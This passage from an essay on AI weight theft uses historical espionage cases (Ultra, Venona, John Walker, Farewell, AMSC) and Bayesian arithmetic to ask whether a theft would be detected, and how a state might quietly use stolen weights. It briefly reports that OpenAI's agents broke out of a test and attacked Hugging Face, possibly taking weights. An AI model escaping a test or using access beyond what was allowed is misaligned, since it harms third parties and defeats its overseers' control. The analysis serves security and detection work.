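During the Second World War, Britain read German radio messages encrypted on the Enigma machine and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. If the Germans had realised their messages were being read, they could have changed their ciphers, so Britain risked losing the source whenever it acted on a message.

Britain managed the risk by limiting who saw the decrypted messages and hiding where the information came from. Special Liaison Units at field headquarters controlled which commanders received the information. When decrypts gave a supply ship's position, the British could send an aircraft to "find" the ship before attacking it, so that the Germans would blame the aircraft. Britain could therefore use its secret often, for ordinary military purposes, without revealing it. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the cover story raised the stealth of each use.

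The cover flights are much better evidence of how Britain protected Ultra than the best-known story about it, that Churchill let the Germans bomb Coventry in November 1940 to keep it secret. Axelrod notes that historians disagree about this story. Anthony Cave Brown believed it, while Michael Howard and David Kahn argued that Britain hadn't deliberately sacrificed the city. *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020) also concludes that protecting Ultra wasn't why the bombing happened.

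Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers read enemy messages, yet the public learned almost nothing about it for about 30 years. The author David Irving discovered the secret while researching a book published in 1964, and agreed not to reveal it. Deutsch's *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* credits Gustave Bertrand and F. W. Winterbotham with starting the many disclosures of the 1970s. Winterbotham had set up the Special Liaison Units, which delivered the decoded intelligence to commanders in the field.

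The Enigma case shows that a government can use a secret regularly and still keep it for decades. It doesn't show how often governments manage this, because people remember the famous successes and never hear of the secrets that are still safe. Bletchley's staff were also trying to win a war, which gave them a stronger reason to stay silent than most intelligence staff have.

A stolen model also differs from a broken cipher because it gets no better after the theft. Breaking Enigma gave Britain new information for as long as the Germans kept using it, so the longer the war was likely to last, the more worthwhile it was to protect the source. Regular access to a developer's newest models would be a closer parallel to Ultra than any single copy.

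### What works against a long secret

If 80,000 Hours is right that China's best models are about six and a half months behind America's, a Chinese agency that had stolen Mythos in April 2026 could expect a domestic model of similar quality by about the end of October. It would have strong reasons to use the copy immediately and give it to as many useful people as possible. If it spent months deciding who could be trusted with the model, as a careful agency might want to, it would lose much of the advantage.

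Wider use needs more chips. The 2.8-terabyte model in the earlier example would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running it would take somewhat more memory. An intelligence service could surely find a few dozen chips. Letting every AI researcher in the country run agents on the model all day might take many thousands. The country's AI companies would want those chips for training and would probably ask where they had gone.

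The number of people who know would grow too. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the secret away in any year, independently of the others. A group of 20 would then have a 98% chance of keeping the secret for a year, but a group of 2,000 would have only a 14% chance. The staff of Bletchley Park did far better, so the real risk per person can be much lower, particularly if most people know only part of the secret. Analysts using a stolen model through an ordinary chat window wouldn't need to know it was stolen, although the replies from a copy of Claude might well identify it as Claude.

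The uses with the largest payoffs tend to involve the most people. One example is speeding up a country's AI research, as the stolen GPT-8 does in Banerjee's hypothetical. China's best AI researchers mostly work at companies and universities, not in spy agencies, so the government would have to tell some of them about the theft or bring the model to them. Selling the copy to another government, which Banerjee thinks might pay $100 million or more, would involve a second bureaucracy that the thief doesn't control.

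The model itself could expose the theft by causing an accident. Bengio and colleagues point out that a thief wouldn't face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to deploy their models safely. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI faced those pressures. A state that ran similar agents with fewer precautions could have the same problem. If agents with Claude's habits attacked a company and Anthropic could find no matching requests in its records, it might well realize that its weights had been stolen.

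### How a small use could stay hidden

A state can avoid most of these problems by using the copy only for small projects. For example, twenty analysts can use a few dozen chips to translate and sort intercepted messages without help from AI companies and without putting anything on anyone else's computers. They gain less than a national research programme would, but they can start immediately and go unnoticed.

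Intelligence services have shown this kind of restraint before. In the SolarWinds hack, which Nevo describes in his interview, attackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service put a backdoor into software updates that 18,000 organisations downloaded. They used it to install malware in only a little over 200 of those organisations, and human operators controlled each attack. Nevo says the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access, even though their targets included the Pentagon, Microsoft and the security firm FireEye.

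Once the copying is over, a state running a stolen model on its own machines can hide the theft more easily than the SolarWinds attackers could hide inside other people's networks, where defenders could look for them. It also may not need to keep the secret for 14 months. By 80,000 Hours' estimate, a Chinese agency that hid its theft for seven months would by then have domestic models about as good as the one it stole.

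Even if the agency used the weights quietly, the developer might still detect the copying or hear about the theft from someone inside the agency. But watching for a suspiciously good rival would help little, because the analysts' work wouldn't improve any public model.

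## How defectors, moles and codebreakers exposed earlier technology theft

A state that runs stolen weights in a closed building still has to trust everyone who knows about them and keep its own messages private. Earlier thieves of secret technology had to do the same. The table lists five thefts and, where the dates are known, roughly how long after each one began the victim first had solid evidence of it. For Fuchs, the table counts the time until investigators identified him.

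| What the thief took | Theft under way by | Evidence arrived | Gap | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb secrets (Klaus Fuchs) | 1941 | Summer 1949 | About 8 years | Decoded Soviet telegrams |
| Western industrial and military technology (the KGB's Line X) | 1970 | 1981 | About 11 years | A KGB officer's documents |
| US Navy cipher settings (John Walker) | October 1967 | November 1984 | 17 years | His former wife |
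| W-88 warhead information | Unknown | 1995 | Unknown | A document from a walk-in source |
| Wind turbine software (American Superconductor) | March 2011 | June 2011 | About 3 months | Technicians checking a turbine |

### Klaus Fuchs and the Venona telegrams

The physicist Klaus Fuchs began passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941, while working in Britain. He later joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, where he was one of several Soviet spies. In *Venona*, the historians Haynes and Klehr write that Fuchs, the physicist Theodore Hall and the technician David Greenglass passed on a way to extract bomb-grade uranium, plans for production plants and the "implosion" technique used in the plutonium bomb.

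American codebreakers found evidence of technology theft while looking for signs that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler. A colonel's fear of such a deal had led the US Army to start studying coded Soviet telegrams in February 1943. The Soviets protected the telegrams with one-time pads, pages of random numbers that the sender adds to a coded message and the receiver subtracts. Nobody can break this system if the sender uses each page only once. But the National Security Agency's *Venona Story* explains that the Soviet centre producing the pads had apparently reused some pages, which made it possible to break some of the messages.

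In December 1946, the codebreaker Meredith Gardner read a two-year-old telegram that listed leading scientists on the Manhattan Project. Telegrams from late 1944 and 1945 referred to Klaus Fuchs only by the cover names "Charles" and "Rest", and investigators didn't work out that both were him until the summer of 1949. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb that year.

Whether a spy came to light depended partly on which office had reported on him. The codebreakers could read 49% of the KGB's telegrams from New York to Moscow in 1944, but only 1.5% of those from Washington in 1945. Suppose that three telegrams mention a spy, and that the codebreakers' chance of reading each is independent of the others. Their chance of reading at least one is 1 − 0.51³, or about 87%, at the New York rate and 1 − 0.985³, or about 4%, at the Washington rate. (The readable Washington telegrams actually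 came in two short runs, in March and June, so the true odds varied from month to month.)

Even when American officials could read a telegram, they often couldn't tell who the spy was. Haynes and Klehr count 349 people in the United States who, according to the telegrams, had covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Officials could not identify nearly 200 of them, who were known only by cover names. One of these unidentified sources was senior enough to have met privately with Churchill and Roosevelt.

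The National Security Agency kept the programme going until 1980, partly because other agencies hoped to identify more of these people. Historians have since also used notes from the KGB's archives. The Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014), which covers both the notes and the telegrams, still gives the real name behind a cover name only "when known".

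Some of the identifications were wrong. A note on one translation matched the cover name "Bumble-bee" to Greenglass, until somebody crossed out his name and wrote in that of the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann. Greenglass was a spy, but matching a spy's cover name to an innocent journalist could have ruined him. The KGB also gave cover names to public figures who had nothing to do with espionage, and in an internal history the National Security Agency (1995) warned that a name in the telegrams was not certain proof that the person had worked for the Soviets.

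### The Farewell documents

In 1970, the Soviet Union set up a KGB unit, Directorate T, to collect Western science and technology through a network of officers called Line X. Gus Weiss, an economic official on the White House's National Security Council staff, was among the few Americans who suspected a coordinated programme. In *The Farewell Dossier*, he recalls that about a third of a 100-member Soviet agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. One Soviet guest visiting the aircraft manufacturer Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

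These were good reasons to investigate, but Weiss and his colleagues couldn't persuade the officials who decided what American intelligence should look for. The officials answered that they had no sources and no evidence of a grand design. They also had no requirement to collect information on technology theft, so they were unlikely to find any evidence.

The proof came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated what Directorate T had collected. He volunteered to help French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell, and he photographed about 4,000 documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and gave over 100 leads to people they had recruited. They also showed that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its collection targets, including some in radar, computers and semiconductors.

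Weiss took part in the American response and is proud of it, so his claims about its success need some caution. But the basic sequence is clear enough. The United States had clues but no proof for most of a decade, until one man whose job gave him access to it provided proof of the whole programme at once.

### John Walker's naval spy ring

In October 1967, a US Navy radio specialist named John Walker went to the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell secrets. He supplied key lists, which gave the settings for the Navy's cipher machines. Three months later, North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with one of the machines on board. According to Naval History's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010), Moscow then had access to the Navy's communications until the United States changed its entire system.

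Walker's wife, Barbara, found a grocery bag of classified documents within a year of his starting to spy. He admitted that he was spying and took her along when he left a package for the KGB. Their daughter Laura persuaded her to tell the FBI in November 1984, long after the divorce. The agent who interviewed her noted that she drank a large glass of vodka and seemed to resent her former husband. He recommended no follow-up, and the Boston office filed his report.

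A month later, a supervisor making a routine check of inactive files noticed the report and sent it to the FBI's office in Norfolk, Virginia, where Walker lived. The FBI arrested him on May 20, 1985. (*Decade of the Spy*, a chapter in a counterintelligence history, dates Barbara's tip to 1985, perhaps because that is when the FBI began to act on it.) Jerry Whitworth, a friend Walker had recruited, had also written to the FBI anonymously in 1984, but he lost his nerve and agents couldn't trace him.

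The Navy had noticed that Soviet ships kept turning up in the right places to watch its exercises. *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) reports that Rich Haver, a senior naval intelligence analyst, had begun to see signs by the early 1970s that the Soviets knew too much. But investigators usually blamed careless talk in public places, or patterns in supply movements that a clever analyst could have interpreted.

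Smith, a Navy captain, suggests several reasons why nobody seriously questioned the ciphers. Replacing them around the world would have been enormously expensive, and the National Security Agency, which was responsible for their security, may have been reluctant to suspect its own systems. Germany had this problem during the Second World War, when the naval service that investigated possible leaks also ran the Enigma ciphers. An AI company's security team could face a similar problem if managers asked it whether its own defences had failed.

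Victims can sometimes infer a breach from the enemy's behaviour. Smith notes that Britain deduced during the war that Germany was reading its naval messages, and stopped the Germans by introducing a better cipher. Haver had the same kind of evidence but couldn't prove his suspicion.

Even after the arrests, the Navy underestimated its loss. Within a month, its most senior officer said the problem was "bounded". Later that summer, the KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko told the FBI that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages.

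### The W-88 and Wen Ho Lee

In 1995, the United States obtained a document suggesting that China had secret information about the W-88, an advanced American nuclear warhead. It came from a "walk-in", somebody who approaches an intelligence service without being recruited. The Nation's *Trulock Is Source of Botched Lee Case* describes the source as a suspected double agent. If that is right, China may have wanted Washington to have the document, though its information could still have been genuine.

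The document showed that information had escaped but not who had passed it on. The FBI investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, who lost his job in March 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *China* says that the Justice Department indicted him that December on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information but never charged him with espionage. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defence information, according to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). His plea did not explain how China had obtained the W-88 information.

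A later review by the federal prosecutor Bellows examined whether the Energy Department's first inquiry had judged Lee and his wife, Sylvia, too early and so encouraged the FBI to focus only on them. An investigation that starts with a list of suspects can easily go wrong this way, because investigators see every odd fact about the person they chose as confirmation. Somebody acting on Coxon's claim that China has spies at OpenAI and Anthropic could make the same mistake with a Chinese researcher.

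According to an opinion column in The Nation, errors in the warhead design pointed to two other laboratories and exonerated Los Alamos. The method is sound in principle. An error that appears in only one laboratory's version of a design shows which version somebody copied, like the misread characters in the Llama3-V dispute. The error wouldn't identify who did the copying, because many people may have handled that version.

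### The turbine with stolen software

American Superconductor, or AMSC, makes software that controls the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. Its largest customer was the Chinese manufacturer Sinovel. Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets* reports that on February 26, 2011, a Sinovel manager emailed a job contract to Dejan Karabasevic, who headed an engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. Nine days later, Karabasevic downloaded AMSC's source code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria. In March, Sinovel abruptly began refusing AMSC's shipments.

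*China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies*, an article reposted to the Infowarrior mailing list, describes AMSC technicians climbing 230 feet inside a Sinovel turbine to investigate a malfunction. AMSC had been testing a new version of its control software on the turbine. EEPower's *China's Sinovel Indicted in the United States for Stealing AMSC Trade Secrets* reports that AMSC discovered in June that Sinovel was using trade secrets stolen from AMSC.

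AMSC discovered the theft within three months, much sooner than the governments did, mainly because Sinovel put the software into machines that AMSC's staff could visit. But the company was badly damaged in that time. WGBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018) reports that AMSC's revenue fell from more than $100 million in the first quarter of 2011 to $9 million in the next, because Sinovel had stopped honouring its contracts. AMSC eventually lost almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce.

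Sinovel argued in court that there was no evidence Karabasevic had taken the code without permission, and that AMSC had failed to protect it. A jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018, nearly seven years after the download. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*, Sinovel had also copied the stolen software into several turbines in Massachusetts, where AMSC has its headquarters. The American companies that built those turbines helped the investigators.

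### Warnings that went nowhere

Barbara Walker, Vetrov and whoever reused the Soviet pads each exposed a theft that the victim might otherwise have missed for years more, so the gaps in the table are a poor guide to how long a typical theft stays secret. If Barbara had reported John Walker in 1968, when she probably found the bag, the Navy would have lost about a year of secrets. He thought he might have kept spying if she had never reported him.

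In several cases, somebody reported espionage and the authorities didn't listen. Whittaker Chambers, a former Soviet agent, had tried to describe Soviet espionage in the United States well before the FBI finally questioned him carefully in 1945. Elizabeth Bentley, a courier who managed spies for the KGB, gave the FBI a statement of about 100 pages that year. She named government employees but had no documents to prove her claims, and her accusations didn't lead directly to any espionage prosecutions. The Venona telegrams later confirmed most of her story.

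The FBI had reason to doubt some of these people, because informants may have taken part in the crime, want revenge or drink too much, and investigators hear many false accusations. But an honest witness to a secret theft will often have the same faults, because outsiders rarely see such thefts. Vetrov was much easier to believe because he brought the KGB's own records.

An AI developer has an advantage over the FBI in this respect, because it has the original weights. If a defector brought out even a small piece of the stolen file, the developer could search its own models for the same sequence of numbers. A match over thousands of numbers would almost certainly not be a coincidence, so it would prove the theft even if the defector was unreliable. As with the W-88 document, though, it might not show who had copied the file.

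### Why a government may not tell the victim

A government that learns of a theft from a spy or a broken code will usually want to keep using that source. If it warns the victim, the victim may dismiss an employee or shut down an account, and the thief may become suspicious and look for an informer or change its codes.

The warning might also reach the spy. Lauchlin Currie, an assistant to President Roosevelt, told the KGB that the FBI was investigating Gregory Silvermaster, whose network then escaped detection and kept spying. Venona also leaked to the Soviets through William Weisband, a KGB agent who worked in the Russian section of the codebreaking headquarters, and Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet spy who regularly received summaries of the translations. The Soviets couldn't take back telegrams the Americans had already collected, but an employee who had stolen a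 model's weights could delete the evidence if warned.

Protecting a source can also prevent a prosecution. The Venona telegrams identified Hall as a spy at Los Alamos, but he didn't confess when the FBI questioned him. Haynes and Klehr say the government never prosecuted him because it had no other direct evidence and wouldn't reveal the telegrams in court. The public first saw Venona translations in July 1995, 46 years after investigators identified Fuchs.

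A government may even want the theft to continue. In January 1982, Weiss proposed supplying Line X with faulty versions of the items on Vetrov's list of what it still wanted. By his account, the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon passed on altered computer chips and turbines, and misleading information about military aircraft. Some American companies helped prepare the goods, but Weiss doesn't mention warning all the companies Line X had stolen from. Warning them all would have given many more people a chance to reveal what the Americans knew.

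Governments may also keep quiet about a theft for diplomatic reasons. In 1945, officials in the Truman administration covered up evidence that government documents had been stolen, partly to protect the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union and partly to avoid a scandal. A government negotiating over trade or AI safety might be just as reluctant to announce that the other side had stolen a model.

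A government that discovers a theft of weights has less to gain from warning the developer quickly. Each month that Walker remained free, the KGB could receive more of the Navy's secrets, but someone who has already copied a model gets no more of it by going undetected. The developer would still want to protect its next model, though an agency worried about exposing its source might think that could wait.

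### What a warning can do

Governments often try to pass on what they know without revealing how they know it. Venona's managers did this even with the president. Haynes and Klehr think the Army's chief of staff, Omar Bradley, probably decided not to tell Truman about the project. Truman received the information in FBI and CIA reports that didn't mention the telegrams. Because he distrusted the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, he suspected the reports exaggerated Soviet spying for political purposes. A chief executive could be similarly suspicious of an official who says the company's weights were stolen but refuses to explain how he knows.

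A warning is more useful if it tells the victim where to look. The tip about Linwei Ding led Google's security staff to uploads they had missed for 19 months. A government could give an AI developer the name of an account, a machine or a range of dates, and let the company find the theft in its own logs. The logs would also provide a cover story for the government's source, as Britain's search flights did for Ultra, because the thief might assume that the company's monitoring had detected the theft.

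This works only while the logs exist, and a tip as late as the one about Walker would probably arrive after the company had deleted them. The company might then be unable to confirm the theft or find the security flaw.

Warnings can also help those who haven't been robbed yet. After the Farewell documents arrived, the CIA's director sent his deputy to brief NATO governments and their intelligence services. Weiss says these meetings led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, which ended Line X's operations in Europe. A government that knew how a thief had got into one AI company could warn the others about the method without naming the victim.

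### What carries over to stolen weights

A weight thief would probably be harder for an intelligence service to catch than the older cases suggest. Walker had to keep photographing documents, leaving packages by the road and travelling to meet the KGB in Vienna. He also needed new helpers after he retired. Each of these gave someone another chance to notice him. A person who copies weights in one night can stop there, much as Karabasevic took AMSC's source code in a single download.

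A short operation also produces fewer messages for a codebreaker to read. Most of the unidentified cover names in the KGB's New York telegrams appear three times or fewer, while Silvermaster, whom the FBI identified, appears several dozen times. Some of the rarely mentioned people may have been minor contacts the KGB had little to say about. Still, somebody who met a foreign officer once, handed over the weights and had no further contact might leave investigators with little more than a cover name.

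Vetrov could expose Line X because the Soviet system needed people like him to assess what it had stolen. A state with a stolen model would likewise need engineers to run it and officials to judge whether it was useful, and any of them could become a source, even if they had never met the thief.

The Soviet Union limited this risk in Walker's case by letting only a handful of KGB officials deal with him or his material. Even Yurchenko learned of the case only because the KGB wanted him to find out how the Americans had caught Walker. The Soviet fleet could act on the deciphered messages without knowing about Walker, so even when many people use stolen information, few may be able to reveal its source.

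How soon a theft is discovered may matter more than how many people were involved. The best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, so a stolen copy could lose much of its value before even a fairly quick investigation finished. A developer that discovered the theft within three months, as AMSC did, would still have time to respond, but it would be too late if the thief went unidentified for roughly eight years, as Fuchs did.

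## What the absence of evidence says

A developer's failure to find any sign of a theft is some evidence, but not proof, that none happened. The evidence is stronger the more likely a theft would have been to produce a sign by now.

### Putting a number on silence

Let p be the probability of theft before the developer considers the lack of evidence, and let d be the detection probability. Assume there are no false alarms. A developer can then hear nothing in two ways. Either somebody stole the weights and left no signal, which has probability p(1 − d), or nobody stole them, which has probability 1 − p. The chance of theft given silence is the share of the total that comes from unnoticed theft:

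P(theft given silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a developer puts the probability that its weights were stolen (p) at 20%, then finds no evidence of theft. If it had a 90% chance of detecting a theft (d), the probability falls to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. If d is 30%, it falls only to 0.14 / 0.94, or about 15%. A developer with excellent monitoring could therefore almost stop worrying about a past theft, while one with poor monitoring should change its estimate only a little.

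When d is low, people who start with very different estimates also end with very different estimates, even if they all reason correctly from the same absence of evidence. With a d of 30%, someone who starts at 5% ends at 3.6%, and someone who starts at 60% ends at 51%.

Real monitoring raises false alarms. The formula still works if staff investigate each one and dismiss it correctly. But staff who see many false alarms may dismiss a real one, much as OpenAI's staff did with the alert of June 27, 2026. The developer then believes it has received no alerts, when it has received many that staff judged harmless.

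The detection probability, d, also rises with time. If half of the thefts still undetected at the start of a year are discovered during it, d is 75% for a theft that happened two years ago but only about 6% for one that happened last month. Finding no evidence then lowers the chance of the older theft from 20% to 5.9%, and the chance of the recent one from 20% to 19.1%. The absence of evidence is therefore least informative about the newest models, which are usually the ones most worth stealing.

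Years without a detection can mislead too, because monitoring may have the same blind spot throughout, such as a connection it never covers. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% estimate that its weights were stolen. It thinks its monitoring is equally likely to be good, with a 90% chance of noticing a past theft each year, or bad, with a 10% chance. If each year brought an independent 50% chance of detection, the average of the two, five years without a detection would cut the chance of theft to 0.8%. But bad monitoring tends to stay bad. If its quality stays the same for all five years, the chance of missing the theft is 0.5 × 0.1⁵ + 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 30%, which leaves the chance of theft at 6.9%.

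### A careless insider, a criminal group and a patient state

A careless insider or a criminal group is much more likely than a patient state to reveal a theft, so each type of thief needs its own detection probability. The next table uses illustrative inputs and assumes that at most one of them has stolen the weights.

| Thief | Chance before considering silence | Detection probability | Chance after silence |
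|---|---|---|---|
| Careless insider | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Criminal group | 5% | 60% | 2.2% |
| Patient state | 10% | 10% | 9.8% |
| Any of them | 20% | 42.5% | 12.6% |

The absence of evidence nearly rules out theft by the careless insider but hardly lowers the probability of theft by the state. The state's share of the total risk therefore rises from half to 78%.

The 10% chance of detecting a theft by a state is the number most worth improving. A state can avoid publishing its copy, but it still has to get the weights out of the developer's systems. If better monitoring of outgoing data had raised that chance to 60%, finding no evidence of theft would have lowered the probability of a state theft to 4.6% and the total probability of theft to 7.5%.

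### Missing fossils and a fishing net

The formula contradicts the popular slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), using the example of fossils. If finding a fossil intermediate between two living species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one should be evidence, however slight, that they don't.

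Sober measures the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which shows why the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" sounds right. Suppose a search of public models has a 5% chance of finding a stolen copy if the weights were stolen, and a 0.1% chance of producing a false match if they were not. A match favours theft by 50 to 1, but finding no match favours no theft by only about 1.05 to 1. The failed search is evidence that the weights were not stolen, but it is so weak that a developer could ignore it.

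Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, argues that geologists who study the distant past sometimes rely on missing evidence even when they had little hope of finding any. He argues that this practice can't be explained by a rule that missing evidence counts only when researchers had a high expectation of finding it. He thinks the missing evidence is useful because it helps them start investigating related assumptions. It seems sensible for a developer to do the same when it finds no sign of theft but had little chance of finding one. Asking why nothing turned up leads to questions the developer can answer, such as how far back its logs go and whether it monitors every connection.

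Sober also discusses cases in which the method of observation limits what people see, including a fishing example that goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington. If the holes in a net let small fish escape, catching only large fish is no evidence that the lake has only large ones, because the catch would be the same either way.

The public record of stolen and leaked weights has this problem, because all three known cases came to light when the files appeared online.

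### Whose silence it is

If somebody has stolen a model and the public has heard nothing, the developer may not have noticed, or the developer or a government may know and be keeping quiet. Each possibility reduces what the public can infer from the lack of reports.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that about fifty experts from government, industry and universities, in discussions in July 2025, were concerned that AI companies were open to "undetected compromise" because breaches take a long time to detect and the companies can't see enough of their own systems. The experts considered it unacceptable to rely on finding intrusions afterwards or hearing about them from somebody else. They gave no detection rate, and developers have since announced better monitoring, so their concern supports a low d in 2025 but doesn't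 show how low it is now.

The public can't rule out that a developer knows about a theft and is hiding it, since companies have kept break-ins quiet before, as OpenAI did in 2023. The developer itself can largely rule this out, at least if its security staff report to its managers.

According to RAND, the public never learned of most of the highly resourced state attacks its experts knew about. This is evidence that known attacks are often kept secret, but we can't use it to estimate how often attacks go unnoticed, because the experts could count only the attacks they had heard about.

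An invented example shows how the three silences combine. Suppose the developer's own monitoring would catch half of all thefts, and intelligence agencies would independently learn of 30%. The agencies warn the developer about a third of the thefts they discover and announce none. The developer announces 40% of the thefts it knows about. Before considering any evidence, everybody puts the chance of a theft at 20%.

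| Who has heard nothing | Chance that they would have heard of a theft | Chance of theft after silence |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 22% | 16.3% |
| An agency that relies on its own sources | 30% | 14.9% |
| The developer | 55% | 10.1% |
| An agency that the developer tells everything | 65% | 8.0% |

The developer can infer more than the public from hearing of no theft, because it would have heard of more thefts. An intelligence agency can infer even more if the developer shares what it finds, but the Federation of American Scientists describes such sharing in the United States as largely voluntary and episodic. An agency with good spies might therefore know less about a particular company than the company's own security team does.

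A specific denial is stronger evidence than silence. After the contractor incident of April 2026, Anthropic said that nobody had taken any weights. A company that knew of a theft would run a serious risk by denying it, so the denial makes a cover-up less likely. It is much weaker evidence against a theft that Anthropic's investigators missed.

### Estimating thefts that nobody found

Statisticians can put an upper limit on the rate of an event they have never seen. If an event has probability r in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing none, which is about 3/n when n is large.

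Suppose that five leading developers each had something worth stealing in every year from 2022 to 2025. That makes 20 developer-years without a confirmed theft, which puts the upper limit on the theft rate at about 14% per developer per year. Even if no theft went undetected, this limit isn't reassuring, because five developers at that rate would suffer a theft about every 17 months.

The calculation also puts an upper limit only on the rate of thefts that would have become public. If 22% of thefts become public, the limit for all thefts rises to about 63% per developer per year. If only 5% do, the limit exceeds 100%, so it doesn't rule out any rate. The method assumes that theft was equally likely each year, although a thief had far more reason to steal a leading model in 2025 than in 2022.

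Another method, capture-recapture, comes from the study of wild animals. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and let them go. The share of marked animals in a second catch then shows roughly what fraction of the population they caught the first time. Investigators can do the same with two lists of cases. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases, with m on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

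Suppose developers had found 10 thefts in their logs and intelligence agencies had found 8, including 4 of the same ones. The agencies would have found 40% of the developers' cases. If they also found 40% of all cases, there would be 20 in total. Together, the developers and agencies would have found 14 different thefts, so about 6 would still be hidden.

This works only if hidden thefts resemble the ones people find. Suppose there are 100 thefts, of which 40 are careless and 60 are careful. Each source independently records half of the careless thefts and none of the careful ones. Each list then has 20 thefts, with 10 in common, and the formula gives a total of 40. That is the correct number of careless thefts, but it leaves out all 60 careful ones, and no one could detect the error from the lists.

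The lists would also influence each other. When an agency warns a developer about a theft, the same case ends up on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. An agency that keeps its cases secret can make the estimate too high, because nobody can see that two reports concern the same theft.

Capture-recapture can't be applied to thefts of leading models' weights, because it needs two overlapping lists of thefts and nobody has published even one confirmed case. The nine leaks and thefts in the earlier table don't help much either, because the table gives only one discovery channel for each.

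The thief's own records would be a much better source. The Soviet telegrams decrypted in the Venona project contained many cover names that nobody could match to a person, which showed that American investigators had missed a large part of Soviet espionage. Nobody has published anything comparable about the theft of AI models.

### What forecasters have predicted

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, is one of the few published attempts to forecast a secret theft. In the scenario, China steals the leading American AI company's best model in early 2027. Dean also polled security professionals at AI security workshops about whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He reports that the answers "showed strong consensus" and treats this as a sign that security was far too weak. Workshop attendees know the field, but they may be unusually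 worried about theft.

Dean assumes that 0.5% of the employees with access to a leading American company's most sensitive information are leaking it to China, rising to 1% in 2026. He bases the lower figure roughly on the share of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project. At 0.5%, a company with 1,000 such employees would have five people leaking information. They could be leaking training methods rather than weights, so this is not a forecast of weight theft. Neither is Coxon's "90% sure", reported by NDTV, which was about the presence of spies.

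In Dean's scenario, the US government discovers the theft within a month. If he were right, a few months without a discovery would be strong evidence that no such theft had happened. The older cases support less confidence, since even American Superconductor, by far the fastest of the five victims to discover a theft, took about three months.

Questions on public forecasting sites are mostly about whether a theft will become known, because someone has to be able to settle them. Manifold's play-money market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models...* gave a 41% chance on May 9, 2026, that a lab would announce that its weights "were compromised in a cyberattack before 2027". Only an announcement by Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic counts, and the company must believe that the attacker took the weights of a proprietary model. The attack must have happened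 after the market opened.

That forecast doesn't directly give the chance of theft. In the invented example above, the public would hear of 22% of thefts, so even if one theft were certain, the chance of an announcement would be only 22%. A price of 41% would then require several thefts, or companies that disclose far more of them. The price could also be a poor estimate. One trader, apparently an automated program, put the chance at 18%, partly because Anthropic had said that its Mythos incident involved no stolen weights.

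The chance that a theft will be confirmed sets a lower bound on the chance that it happened, because nobody can correctly confirm a theft that never happened. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...* asks whether OpenAI's agents took any of the company's own weights during the attack on Hugging Face. On September 9, 2026, its 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that somebody would confirm this by the deadline. If they were right, the chance that the agents took weights was at least 7%, and it could have been much higher.

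Other forecasting questions have similar limits. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights...* stood at 50% in December 2025, but almost nobody had traded on it, so the number means little. A question on Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, from December 2024, asks whether a frontier laboratory's weights will "be stolen or leaked before January 1, 2030". This is more directly about theft, but whoever settles it can count only the cases that have come to light.

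In May 2022, Metaculus asked in *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) whether a leak or hack would expose a large Meta language model by 2023. The median of 57 forecasts was 1%, and the question resolved as No. This was a good forecast of a public leak, but the question would also have resolved as No if a thief had stolen the weights and kept them private, so the result can't show whether the forecasters could predict secret theft.

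### A belief that silence cannot lower

Someone who believes a perfectly discreet state has stolen the weights has set d to zero, so silence leaves p unchanged. A critic could reasonably object that this belief is unfalsifiable, since its holder will never have to give it up.

The objection is right that treating silence as a sign of how skilled the thieves are is a common mistake. Under the formula, silence can lower the probability of theft or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. If a signal would raise the probability, silence has to lower it at least a little. With p at 20% and d at 30% again, there is a 6% chance of a signal, which would raise the probability of theft to 100%, and a 94% chance of silence, which would lower it to 14.9%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the original 20%.

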